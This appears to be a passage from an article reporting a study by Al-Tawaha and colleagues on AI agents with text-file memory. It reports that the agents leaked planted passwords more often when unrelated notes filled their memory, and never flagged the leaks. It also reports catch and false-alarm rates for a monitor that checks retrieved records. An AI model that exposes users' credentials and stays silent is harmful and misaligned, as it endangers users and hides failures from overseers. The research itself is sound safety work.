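Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. They planted recognisable passwords and checked whether the agents exposed them during 20 routine programming tasks. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes made the agents expose passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and software. The agents never flagged the problem. The researchers suggest that the extra notes drew the agents' attention away from safety instructions and made handling passwords seem routine.

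In their results, the safest design forgets old records, which would include the rare event the memory is meant to preserve. A better precaution is to limit each search, before comparing any keys, to records that the current user may see. This would keep one patient's notes out of another's reply without deleting them.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved records before the model replies. It caught 97% of the unsafe cases in the medical office and 98% in a university registrar's office. Judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings in the medical office were false alarms, as were more than half at the registrar's. If the assistant answered without its memory after every warning, it would often lose records it could safely have used.
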